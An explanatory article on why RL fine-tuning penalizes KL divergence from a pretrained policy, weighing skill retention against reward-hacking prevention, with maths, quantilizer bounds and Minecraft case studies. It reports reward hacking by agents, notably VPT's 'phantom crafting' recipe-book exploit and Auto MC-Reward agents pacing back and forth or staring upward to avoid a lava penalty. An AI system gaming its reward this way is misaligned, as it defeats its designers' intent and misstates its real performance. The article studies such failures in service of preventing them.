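# Why reinforcement learning agents are penalized for leaving a pretrained policy: keeping skills or preventing exploits

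## The KL penalty and the two reasons given for it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game, a simulator or a conversation, and a scoring rule returns a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. It does this by changing the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network.

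A policy that begins with random behavior may take a very long time to earn any reward, so developers often start from one that already behaves sensibly. A common way to get one is behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict the actions people took in recorded demonstrations. Pretraining a language model on human text is nearly the same, with words as the actions. Reinforcement learning then trains the pretrained network further, in a step called fine-tuning. Many developers keep a frozen copy of the starting network, the reference policy, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained policy moves away from it. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

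Two reasons for this KL penalty recur in the literature. It may preserve useful abilities that further training would otherwise erase, and it may prevent reward hacking, behavior that scores well but defeats the designer's purpose. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, a paper on language models, give both reasons in a single sentence, though their abstract mentions only reward hacking. Others give just one reason. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses abilities it already had while it trains on something else. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, worried about the same loss in their Minecraft agent. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, treat the penalty as the standard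 defense against reward hacking. The formula is much the same in all these papers, which makes it easy to cite evidence for one reason as if it supported the other.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

Take a single situation. Let p(a) be the probability that the trained policy gives to action a, and p₀(a) the probability that the reference policy gives to it. The KL divergence from one to the other is

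KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / p₀(a) )

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two policies agree on every action and positive otherwise. With r(a) for the reward, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(a) · r(a) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The penalty coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and departure from the reference policy.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Divide J by −β, so that the task becomes one of minimizing, and gather the terms under one logarithm. The quantity to minimize is then the sum of p(a) · ln( p(a) / [p₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)] ). The expression in square brackets does not add up to one over all actions, so divide it by its total, Z. What remains is a KL divergence between p and the rescaled expression, minus ln Z, which p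 cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments are identical. The best policy is therefore

p(a) = p₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each action by a factor that rises exponentially with the action's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In a game of many moves, the formula keeps the same form, but r(a) is replaced by the expected total of rewards and penalties after the move.

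At this optimum, actions with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. The probability of each action depends only on its reward and its reference probability, so an exploit and a real improvement that match on both are equally likely.

How much the penalty protects against exploits then depends on β. Suppose an exploit has probability 0.001 under the reference policy and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. The best policy uses the exploit with probability 0.0027 when β = 1, 0.13 when β = 0.2, and 0.96 when β = 0.1. Designers cannot calculate the right β from the formula, because they do not know in advance which actions are exploits or how much reward those will earn.

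### The two directions of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so exchanging p and p₀ changes the penalty. Most authors call KL(p ‖ p₀), with the trained policy first, the reverse KL, and KL(p₀ ‖ p), with the reference policy first, the forward KL. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) defines the terms this way, but He and colleagues use "forward" for a penalty with the trained policy first. The names "policy-first" and "reference-first" avoid this ambiguity.

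A worked example shows what is at stake. Suppose the reference policy performs some useful skill with probability 0.10 in a certain situation, and training pushes this down to 0.001, with all other behavior lumped together as the alternative. The reference-first divergence is

0.10 · ln(0.10/0.001) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.999) ≈ 0.37

and the policy-first divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/0.10) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.90) ≈ 0.10

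Now suppose an exploit's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.10. The two values swap, so the policy-first penalty is 0.37 and the reference-first penalty is 0.10. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the general rule similarly. The reference-first direction penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to what the reference policy does, and the policy-first direction discourages output that is unlikely under the reference policy.

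The gap widens if the skill disappears altogether, because the reference-first penalty becomes infinite while the policy-first penalty stops at ln(1/0.90), about 0.105. The policy-first penalty thus penalizes losing the whole skill barely more than losing 99 percent of it. The gradients, the pushes that training applies to the network's raw score for an action, follow the same pattern. By the formulas in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, the reference-first penalty pushes the faded skill back up with a force of 0.099. The policy-first penalty does so with a force of only about 0.005, because its push scales with the probability the trained policy still gives to the action. For the risen exploit, the policy-first penalty pushes down about four times as hard as the reference-first penalty.

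The optimum changes too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy under a reference-first penalty as β · p₀(a) / (λ − r(a)), where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential is gone. Applied to the exploit described above, the two formulas give quite different answers for the same coefficient:

| β | Exploit probability, policy-first penalty | Exploit probability, reference-first penalty |
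|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

At moderate strength, the policy-first penalty prevents the exploit much better than the reference-first penalty. When the coefficient is too small to prevent the exploit, the reference-first penalty still preserves more of the agent's earlier behavior than the policy-first penalty does (0.10 against 0.04).

In theory, a designer who wants to keep skills should put the reference policy first in the KL divergence, and a designer who fears exploits should put the trained policy first. Practice follows this only loosely. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) calls the policy-first form arguably the more popular, and notes that some language-model training code effectively applies the reference-first form. Convenience is part of the reason.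 *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that a trainer can estimate the policy-first divergence from samples the current policy already produces, whereas an unbiased gradient for the reference-first divergence needs samples from the reference policy. Controlling one divergence also does not control the other. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both while training language models with a policy-first penalty, and found that raising β shrank the policy-first divergence drastically, while the reference-first divergence fell much more slowly and stayed large.

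### Where the penalty applies

These figures all describe one situation, and they matter only if the training procedure computes the penalty there. Usually it computes the penalty only in situations that the current policy visits. In language-model training, as Lambert describes it, the model being trained writes a text, and the software compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the words in that text.

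This can be a serious gap for preserving skills. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into situations close to the start and situations the agent reaches only after mastering the early ones, such as the later levels of a game. An agent that rarely gets past the first level generates almost no data from the second. Its network can lose the ability to play the second level with almost no effect on a penalty computed on visited situations, whichever policy comes first in the formula. The paper therefore distinguishes between two reference-first penalties, kickstarting, which uses situations the current policy visits, and a version that uses situations stored from pretraining.

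An agent that uses an exploit visits the situations where it occurs, so the exploit can't stay hidden in unvisited situations. But a penalty on action probabilities can miss how much an exploit matters, because it compares choices without considering where they lead. A slight but persistent change in steering, for example, is enough to put a car in another lane. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead, which describe how often each policy visits each situation, or each pair of situation and action, over time.

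### Skill retention and exploit suppression

The first reason for the penalty is skill retention. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so training that improves one part of a task can damage performance on another. If skill retention explains the penalty's benefit, an agent trained without the penalty should lose identifiable abilities of the reference policy even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants. Other methods of preserving old knowledge, such as mixing in old data or restricting changes to important parameters, should also help. Where the lost ability would have earned reward later in the task, the penalized agent should end with more training reward than the unpenalized one.

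Exploit suppression concerns the gap between the proxy reward normally used in training and the true reward, which is what the designer wants. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using only a base policy for comparison. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy encounters, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves true reward below what the base policy achieved. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe the hoped-for protection as keeping very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. They consider the policy-first direction suited to this purpose. If the penalty suppresses exploits, the unpenalized agent should earn more proxy reward and less true reward than the penalized agent.

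The two claims often predict opposite effects on training reward. The penalty raises reward in the long run if it preserves a skill the task needs, but lowers reward if it blocks an exploit. However, training reward doesn't reveal the loss of a skill that the training task never uses, so detecting that loss requires a separate test. Some symptoms also fit either claim. When a language model starts producing repetitive or garbled text during training, it may have found text that a faulty scoring model rates highly, or it may have lost its ability to write coherently.

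The penalty in that example could also serve a third purpose. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximizing reward alone drives a language model toward producing only its single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward misspecification. A KL penalty prevents it by keeping the model's output varied, which is neither suppressing an exploit nor quite preserving a skill.

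A penalty can also improve an agent's apparent performance in other ways. A pretrained policy tends to take sensible actions, so staying near it guides exploration. Baker and colleagues hoped that latent skills would keep helping their agent explore throughout training. A penalty can also keep each update small, but for that purpose it should measure distance from the policy just before the update, not from the original one. He and colleagues treat these as two separate penalties, one for stable training and one against reward hacking. When they instead used a single penalty that pulled toward a blend of the original and current policies, judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's in 88 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent under the standard arrangement. Closeness to a human reference policy can also be valuable in itself, as when an agent has to play or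 drive among people who expect human conventions.

Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for training reasoning models and tool-using agents omit the KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3. Lambert's explanation is that automatically checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned ones, and that in long tasks with tools, drift between the policy being trained and the policy generating the data causes more trouble than drift from the starting point.

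### The quantilizer bound

The quantilizer is an especially clean version of the safety idea behind exploit suppression. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left.

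The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer rescales probabilities. The retained actions had total probability q, so rescaling them to a total of 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is then at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Suppose people take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, and it does a million units of harm each time. Their expected harm from it is 1 unit per decision. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 units, even if the disastrous action has the highest score. In that case, an agent that maximizes the score takes the action every time and does the full million units of harm.

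The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it needs an upper limit on how far the score can understate an action's true worth. If the unscored part of an action can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation of the demonstrations keeps any guarantee. The demonstrations must also be decent, because the bound is a multiple of whatever harm they contain. Repetition weakens the protection too, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the demonstrations.

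A KL penalty gives a similar bound under narrower conditions. When the trained policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, no action at the exact optimum is more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the pretrained policy, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. This factor, which plays the role of 1/q, is about 148 for R = 1 and β = 0.2, and about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. The bound depends on the optimal policy being random. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* observes that an agent that merely adds a term for the demonstrator's probabilities to its score still tends to settle on one fixed action, and if that action does great hidden harm, the loss is unbounded. The KL penalty avoids this because it also penalizes the policy for concentrating probability on a few actions.

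If rewards have no upper limit, neither does the factor exp(R/β). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines reward errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. An agent can then raise its expected reward by giving a tiny probability to outputs with enormous mistaken rewards. Raising the probability of such an output from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand adds less than 0.002 to the KL divergence. If the output's reward is a million, expected reward rises by 100. This particular failure does not occur when rewards are bounded or light-tailed.

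Another weakness is that the reference policy is, in practice, only an imitation of trusted people. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a small probability. An agent identical to the imitator then has zero KL divergence from the imitator and infinite KL divergence from the people. Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator in situations without precedent. Such an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviors it has never had the chance to observe, so an agent can pursue near-maximal reward with only a modest KL divergence from the imitator, even where the people being imitated would never act that way. How closely neural networks resemble this ideal imitator is an empirical question.

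### Four questions for the evidence

In theory, then, a KL penalty can suppress exploits, but it isn't guaranteed to. How well an experiment tests for this effect depends on whether an exploit was available, whether the experimenters measured true reward separately, whether the runs with and without the penalty were otherwise matched, and whether retained skill or slower learning could explain the difference.

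If the reward cannot be earned in an unwanted way, or no agent in the experiment finds such a way, any benefit from the penalty must have some other source. The strongest evidence that an exploit was available is an unpenalized agent that uses it. A separate measure of success is also needed, because the training score can rise whether the agent is succeeding at the task or exploiting the reward. This measure can be a hidden scoring rule, human judgment or a count of the forbidden behavior.

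Carey's own experiments do well on both counts. In one, a simulated car has to cross a hill to reach a finish line, but its proxy reward is its displacement to the right, and an agent trained on that proxy parks on the right-hand hill. In another, a pinball agent can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey scored every agent on both true and proxy reward. Across three such tasks, quantilizers obtained more true reward than the agents that maximized the proxy, but only one quantilizer, in a task with a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations.

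Carey's quantilizers learned by behavior cloning from the better demonstrations, while the proxy maximizers learned by reinforcement learning. Because the training methods differed, the comparison supports staying near human behavior in general but cannot isolate the effect of a penalty. To isolate it, an experiment would have to vary only the penalty coefficient and keep the starting network, reward, algorithm and amount of training the same.

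Even a matched comparison leaves the fourth question open. An agent that has forgotten how to do the task properly may fall back on an exploit because it can do nothing better, and a penalty that preserved the skill would then reduce exploitation without discouraging the exploit itself. The penalty may also reduce exploitation by slowing learning. *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised the KL coefficient in training on mathematics problems and found that the penalty delayed a collapse in performance but led to much lower accuracy, because the model stayed too close to its starting point. An agent slowed this way may be free of exploits at the end of an experiment only because it has not yet found them. Running it for longer, or comparing agents at equal proxy reward instead of equal training time, helps to distinguish a penalty that stops an exploit from one that postpones it.

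## Minecraft: the video-pretrained agent and the crafting exploit

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a large, randomly generated world of blocks and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play it with a screen, mouse and keyboard, as people do. They added a KL penalty to keep the agents from forgetting skills, and trained one agent without it for comparison. Four years later, a collection of anecdotes about AI systems disclosed that another of their agents had learned to exploit the reward, apparently with the penalty in place. The project is therefore relevant to both reasons for the penalty, but its only controlled comparison was meant to test skill retention.

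### Learning to play from video

The human interface makes Minecraft very hard to learn by trial and error. The game runs at 20 frames per second, and the agent chooses an action for every frame. To collect one log from a tree directly in front of it, the agent has to attack for 60 frames in a row. An agent that attacked or paused at random with equal probability would succeed about once in a billion billion tries.

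People have posted an enormous amount of Minecraft video online that could give an agent a better start, but the videos do not record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues' method, Video PreTraining (VPT), fills in the missing actions before the agent learns from the videos.

The researchers first paid contractors to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. On 1,962 hours of these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result of the action. On recordings held back from training, the model identified 90.6 percent of keypresses correctly.

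The team then gathered about 270,000 hours of video from the web, filtered it to about 70,000 hours of ordinary play without overlays or logos, and used the inverse dynamics model to label the actions. Behavior cloning on the labeled video produced what they call the foundation model. It could chop down trees, make planks and occasionally build a crafting table, the block players use to make most tools. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

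Baker and colleagues created the early-game model by giving the foundation model a second round of behavior cloning on the subset of videos whose descriptions suggested the start of a new game. The early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the foundation model but showed no new kinds of behavior. They used both models as starting points for reinforcement learning.

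### The road to a diamond pickaxe

The goal in reinforcement learning was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world, a task that usually takes proficient players more than 20 minutes. An agent would almost never reach this goal by chance, so the reward function also gave credit for the items needed along the way, up to a limit for most of them.

| Items | Maximum reward |
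|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table | 1 for each kind, 4 in total |
| Wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 for each kind, 4 in total |
| Coal, torches | 2 for each kind, 4 in total |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 for each kind, 12 in total |
| Diamonds | 8/3 per diamond, no limit |
| Diamond pickaxes | 8 per pickaxe, no limit |

Training lasted about six days and covered roughly 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. An agent that started from random behavior received almost no reward. The agent that started from the foundation model reached a reward of about 13, and the one that started from the early-game model reached about 25. By the end, the early-game agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 percent, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players given the same task reached these milestones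 in 57, 15 and 12 percent of episodes, respectively.

### A penalty designed to fade

Both of these pretrained agents trained with the penalty

ρ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where ρ is the penalty coefficient. Baker and colleagues credit the idea to AlphaStar, an agent that played StarCraft II. The pretrained policy comes first, so this is the direction that reacts strongly when the agent stops doing something its reference policy does.

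The researchers hoped to protect skills that, for the most part, the agent had never displayed. For instance, the foundation model had trained on videos of people smelting iron in furnaces, but on its own it never completed all the steps that come before smelting. Whatever it had learned about furnaces would earn no reward until it had a furnace, fuel and ore. Before then, thousands of updates aimed at collecting wood could overwrite that knowledge.

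The penalty also replaced the entropy bonus, a common addition to the reward that favors varied actions. The bonus encourages exploration by pushing an agent toward uniformly random actions when it has no reason to prefer any of them, but random keypresses in Minecraft rarely lead to new situations. In the same circumstances, the penalty pushes the agent toward what a human player would probably do, which is much more likely to lead to them.

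Baker and colleagues found that a high coefficient kept the agent from optimizing the reward properly and a low one failed to protect its skills, so they started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration. This halves the coefficient about every 1,400 iterations and brings it to about 0.027 after the full 4,000.

Fading the penalty suits skill retention because the skill needs protection only temporarily. Once the agent smelts iron regularly, the reward for iron ingots reinforces the skill directly, so the penalty is no longer needed. After that, the penalty mostly prevents the agent from improving on its human examples. Baker and colleagues wanted the agent to eventually be free to maximize the reward, however far this took it from the pretrained policy.

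That freedom is exactly what a designer worried about exploits would not want to grant. An exploit goes on paying for as long as the flaw in the reward remains, so the temptation does not fade along with the penalty. Take the earlier example of an exploit with a reference probability of 0.001. Under a reference-first penalty with a coefficient of 1, the best policy uses it about 3 percent of the time. If the coefficient then decays as it did in the Minecraft runs, it falls to 0.135 after 4,000 iterations, and the best policy uses the exploit 86 percent of the time. (The coefficients in this example are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.2, because the Minecraft training algorithm rescales rewards.)

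A fading penalty could still provide some protection if playing as intended eventually earns more reward than the exploit. The agent would then need the penalty only until it had learned to play that way. But a designer who relies on this has to know that the exploit earns less, which requires knowing what the exploit is.

### The run without the penalty

To check that the penalty mattered, Baker and colleagues trained an agent without it, starting from the early-game model. Progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the early-game model could already obtain before reinforcement learning. Those items are worth at most 4 points in total, while the penalized agent reached a reward of about 25.

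Baker and colleagues conclude that the unpenalized agent probably forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while improving at the first few. This fits the skill-retention explanation, because the penalty raised training reward by a wide margin. The runs diverged while the penalty was close to full strength, since under the decay schedule the penalized run's coefficient was still about 0.17 at 100,000 episodes.

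The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Each condition had only one training run because of the cost. Baker and colleagues argue that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs, but they did not measure the variation here. The two runs also used different learning rates, which control how much each update changes the network. At the standard rate, the unpenalized agent did not even learn to collect logs. The team tried five rates and reported the best, 15 percent of the standard rate.

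Choosing the best learning rate gave the unpenalized agent a fairer chance, but it meant that the comparison changed both the learning rate and the penalty. A lower learning rate can slow an agent down and may have made the stall harder to escape, but it does not easily explain a stall of more than a million episodes.

The agent trained at the standard rate could not collect logs, although the early-game model it started from could. This is arguably a clearer case of lost ability than the main comparison, where the missing skills had never appeared. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevented overly large changes in the first iterations, before the network had learned to estimate future rewards. If so, part of the penalty's benefit came from stabilizing training, and a penalty on the size of each update might have done the same.

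The unpenalized agent may also have stalled because it explored too little. The penalty had replaced the entropy bonus, and the published settings mention an entropy bonus only for the agent that started from random behavior, so the unpenalized agent seems to have had neither to encourage exploration. It may have stopped trying the actions that lead to a pickaxe, even if its network still contained the skill. An unpenalized run with an entropy bonus would have helped to separate these explanations, though the bonus would have pushed the agent toward random actions rather than human ones.

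Baker and colleagues inferred forgetting from the agent's lack of progress. The most direct test would have been to give the stalled agent a crafting table, planks and sticks and see whether it could still make a pickaxe, but they report no such test. Later experiments in NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a simulated robot arm tested for forgetting more directly.

It is also unclear how the penalty protected skills the agent was not yet using. Baker and colleagues do not mention using stored human play at this stage, so they presumably computed the penalty on the agent's own games, which contained few or no furnaces early in training. Preserving the agent's behavior around trees and crafting tables may have indirectly preserved its other skills, since they share the same network parameters, but the researchers did not examine this.

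### Phantom crafting

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, more than half of them newly supplied by the researchers involved. One is about the VPT agents. Jeff Clune is the last author of both this paper and the VPT paper, so the account comes from people close to the original work.

The exploit involves Minecraft's recipe book, a menu that helps players craft. *GROOT* (2023), which presents another Minecraft agent, lists the normal steps for making a crafting table with it. The player opens the inventory, clicks the recipe button, clicks the crafting table, and drags the finished table into the inventory. After the player clicks the crafting table, the game fills a small crafting grid with the ingredients.

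Dharna and colleagues explain that a player who clicks on a recipe and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills can make the item appear in the inventory anyway. The player has spent no materials on this phantom item and cannot use it. The game does not record a crafting event, but the reward function counted the item as obtained.

The agent trained from the foundation model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table without having a table to work on, so it could not make a wooden pickaxe. This is a clear exploit, and an unusually self-defeating one, because it earns the agent 1 point but prevents it from earning many more.

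The agent trained from the early-game model did not pick up the habit. The researchers hypothesize that the early-game model had a stronger tendency to gather resources and make tools properly. Dharna and colleagues describe that model as trained only on the first few minutes of human games. According to the 2022 paper, however, it was the foundation model with extra training on early-game videos, so it had learned from the same broad collection of play. If the hypothesis is right, the agent was probably protected by a higher chance of crafting correctly, not by a lack of exposure to other behavior. An agent that often makes real tables soon learns how they are useful. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent regularly reaches the more valuable items, it will abandon the phantom ones as a dead end.

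Dharna and colleagues do not mention the KL penalty, but Baker and colleagues list one set of training settings for all their main runs, with exceptions only for the unpenalized agent and the one that started from random behavior. The agent that started from the foundation model should therefore have had the standard penalty, unless the anecdote describes an earlier, unpublished run.

A penalty of this kind is probably a weak obstacle to the exploit. The reference-first direction is the weaker one against exploits, and this exploit requires very little unusual behavior. The agent opens the inventory and clicks a recipe, as human players do, then presses the key to close the inventory a moment too soon. Human players press that key all the time, and the mistimed press takes up only a few of the 12,000 frames in an episode. A penalty that compares action probabilities frame by frame would therefore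 increase very little, even though those few frames determine the rest of the game.

This case shows that a pretrained human policy and a KL penalty do not reliably prevent exploits, at least with this formula and strength. The penalty may still have affected the exploit, but neither paper reports an otherwise identical agent trained from the foundation model without it. Without the penalty, the agent might have found the exploit sooner, used it more often, or never progressed far enough to find it.

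The comparison between the two starting points also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The early-game agent started from a different network and so had a different reference policy, because the penalty pulls each agent toward its starting policy. Either difference could explain its better behavior. An experimenter could separate the two by starting both agents from the same network and giving them different reference policies.

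The exploit may also have affected the original ablation. The unpenalized early-game agent stalled just after learning to obtain crafting tables, which is where an agent with phantom tables would get stuck. If its tables were phantoms, the penalty may have helped by preventing an exploit, and the experiment usually read as evidence that the penalty preserves skills would partly be evidence that it prevents exploits. Dharna and colleagues say that the exploit did not occur when training from the early-game model, which counts against this explanation, but they do not say whether that includes the unpenalized run. Counting crafting events, rather than items obtained, could settle the question.

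This possibility also means that training reward can't always distinguish between the two reasons. The phantom table yields less reward than honest play in the long run, so an agent that kept using the exploit would have a low training reward, just like one that had forgotten how to make tools.

### Two accounts of one failure

The 2022 and 2026 papers give conflicting accounts of what happened to the agent trained from the foundation model. In 2022, Baker and colleagues wrote that it learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, then failed to smelt iron. They attributed this to the foundation model being too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had everything it needed, which left reinforcement learning with almost no successes to build on. In the 2026 account, the agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for making a pickaxe, and the researchers hypothesize that phantom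 crafting was the main reason.

The two descriptions can hardly both apply to the same finished agent. In Minecraft, a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine cobblestone and a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore. Ore is mined, not crafted, so the recipe book cannot supply ore that the agent never mined. The published average reward of 13 also supports this. All the items up to the furnace are worth at most 8 points together, so the agent must also obtain a good deal of coal, torches or iron.

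The 2022 paper is the better source on how far the agent got, because it includes training curves for each item. The 2026 paper is the only source for the exploit, and its description of the mechanism is too specific to dismiss as a vague recollection. That description may refer to a preliminary run or an early stage of training. The 2022 paper mentions preliminary runs with different settings, including a penalty coefficient of 0.4, but the ones it describes began from other models.

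The agent may also have made phantom furnaces, which would be another way to reconcile the accounts, though neither paper proposes it. A phantom furnace would earn the full reward for a furnace but be useless for smelting, which matches the point where the published run got stuck. Without records of crafting events, this remains a guess.

The disagreement matters because the two explanations lead to different conclusions about the penalty. If the agent failed because the foundation model almost never smelted iron, a penalty for leaving that model could not have helped much, because there was little skill to retain. If it failed because of phantom crafting, a better deterrent or a corrected reward might have let it continue. In principle, phantom crafting could be fixed simply by rewarding crafted items only when the game records a crafting event.

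### Later Minecraft agents

Other researchers adopted the penalty quickly, usually for the reason given in the VPT paper. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, built DECKARD, an agent that uses a language model to guess which items a player needs to make others. For each item it has to collect, DECKARD trains a separate small module attached to a VPT model whose original parameters stay almost entirely fixed. The penalty again replaced the entropy bonus. Its coefficient started at 0.1 and was multiplied by 0.999 each iteration, so that the penalty would prevent forgetting early in training but still let the agent reach the best policy later.

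Nottingham and colleagues write that their experiments reaffirmed the importance of the penalty, but they give no figures. The claim is somewhat surprising because, with separate modules, learning to collect sand cannot overwrite the ability to collect logs. The penalty must have either protected skills useful within a single task, such as walking toward a target or holding down the attack button, or guided exploration.

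DECKARD could not have repeated the phantom-crafting exploit. The simulator it used did not support crafting through menus, so Nottingham and colleagues removed the action that opens the inventory and added 254 actions that each craft one item instantly.

Exploits did appear in *Auto MC-Reward*, a system in which GPT-4 writes the reward function as code, studies the trained agent's failures and revises the code. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) pretrained their agents on about 153 hours of play generated by another Minecraft program, so the reference policy imitated software rather than people. They followed VPT in adding a KL penalty, which they say was meant to prevent forgetting and overly aggressive updates.

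In the main example, the agent was underground with an iron pickaxe and had to find diamonds. The first version of the reward encouraged movement, and the agent collected it by moving back and forth. GPT-4 rewrote the code to reward visits to new places. Because lava had been killing the agent, a later version penalized it whenever lava stayed in view. The agent responded by looking straight up or down, which kept lava out of sight but stopped it from exploring. GPT-4 then added a constraint on the viewing angle, and the agent learned to turn away from lava and continue searching.

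The penalty did not stop either exploit, and each was fixed with a better reward. As with the VPT exploit, the individual actions were ordinary ones for a Minecraft player, such as stepping forward, stepping back and looking up. The behavior was unusual because it continued for so long, which is easier to see in the places and views an agent visits over time than in the probability of its next action. Li and colleagues do not report a comparison without the penalty here, so the penalty may still have made such behavior less common.

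Their results also include a case where the agent lost most of its skill. The pretrained agent found diamonds in 38.9 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for success, it found them in 0.5 percent, and agents often stood looking upward, unable to break the blocks around them. The full system reached 45.2 percent. The paper describes one training procedure for its reinforcement learning runs, so the penalty presumably applied to the failed agent as well. If so, it was not enough to keep the agent near its original skill level when the reward offered almost no guidance.

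In a larger project, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) kept the penalty and compared training with and without it. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, they trained an agent called ROCKET-3 on about 100,000 Minecraft tasks, such as approaching, breaking or shooting an object marked in a picture taken from another viewpoint. With the penalty, average success rose from 7 to 28 percent. Without it, performance fluctuated and collapsed later in training.

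Cai and colleagues put the trained policy first in the KL divergence, the direction better suited to deterring exploits, but their stated purpose was to preserve knowledge and stabilize training. Their results fit that purpose. The simulator gave a reward when the target object changed in the required way. An agent exploiting this check would have kept a high score, but the unpenalized agents collapsed. It is harder to tell whether they forgot skills or suffered from unstable updates. They measured retention in one respect. The network had also learned in pretraining to predict where the target was and whether it was visible, and it could still do so almost as well after reinforcement learning, which did not train those predictions. But this before-and-after comparison does not show what would have happened without the penalty.

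Some agents have no pretrained policy, so such a penalty does not apply to them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its version of the game let the agent break blocks without holding a key down for as long.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, starts from human play and brings the penalty back. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) first trained a world model, a network that predicts what the game will show after each action, on 2,541 hours of contractor recordings. They then cloned the players' behavior and improved the cloned policy by reinforcement learning entirely within the world model's predictions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. It obtained them in 0.7 percent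 of hour-long test games and made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent.

Dreamer 4's penalty is closer to exploit suppression than VPT's. It has a weight of 0.3 and, unlike VPT's, puts the trained policy first in the KL divergence. Hafner and colleagues say they chose this direction to keep the policy within "reasonable behaviors". This made sense because neural networks produced both the simulated game and the reward. A policy that strayed far from human play could reach situations where those networks were wrong and earn rewards that the real game would not give.

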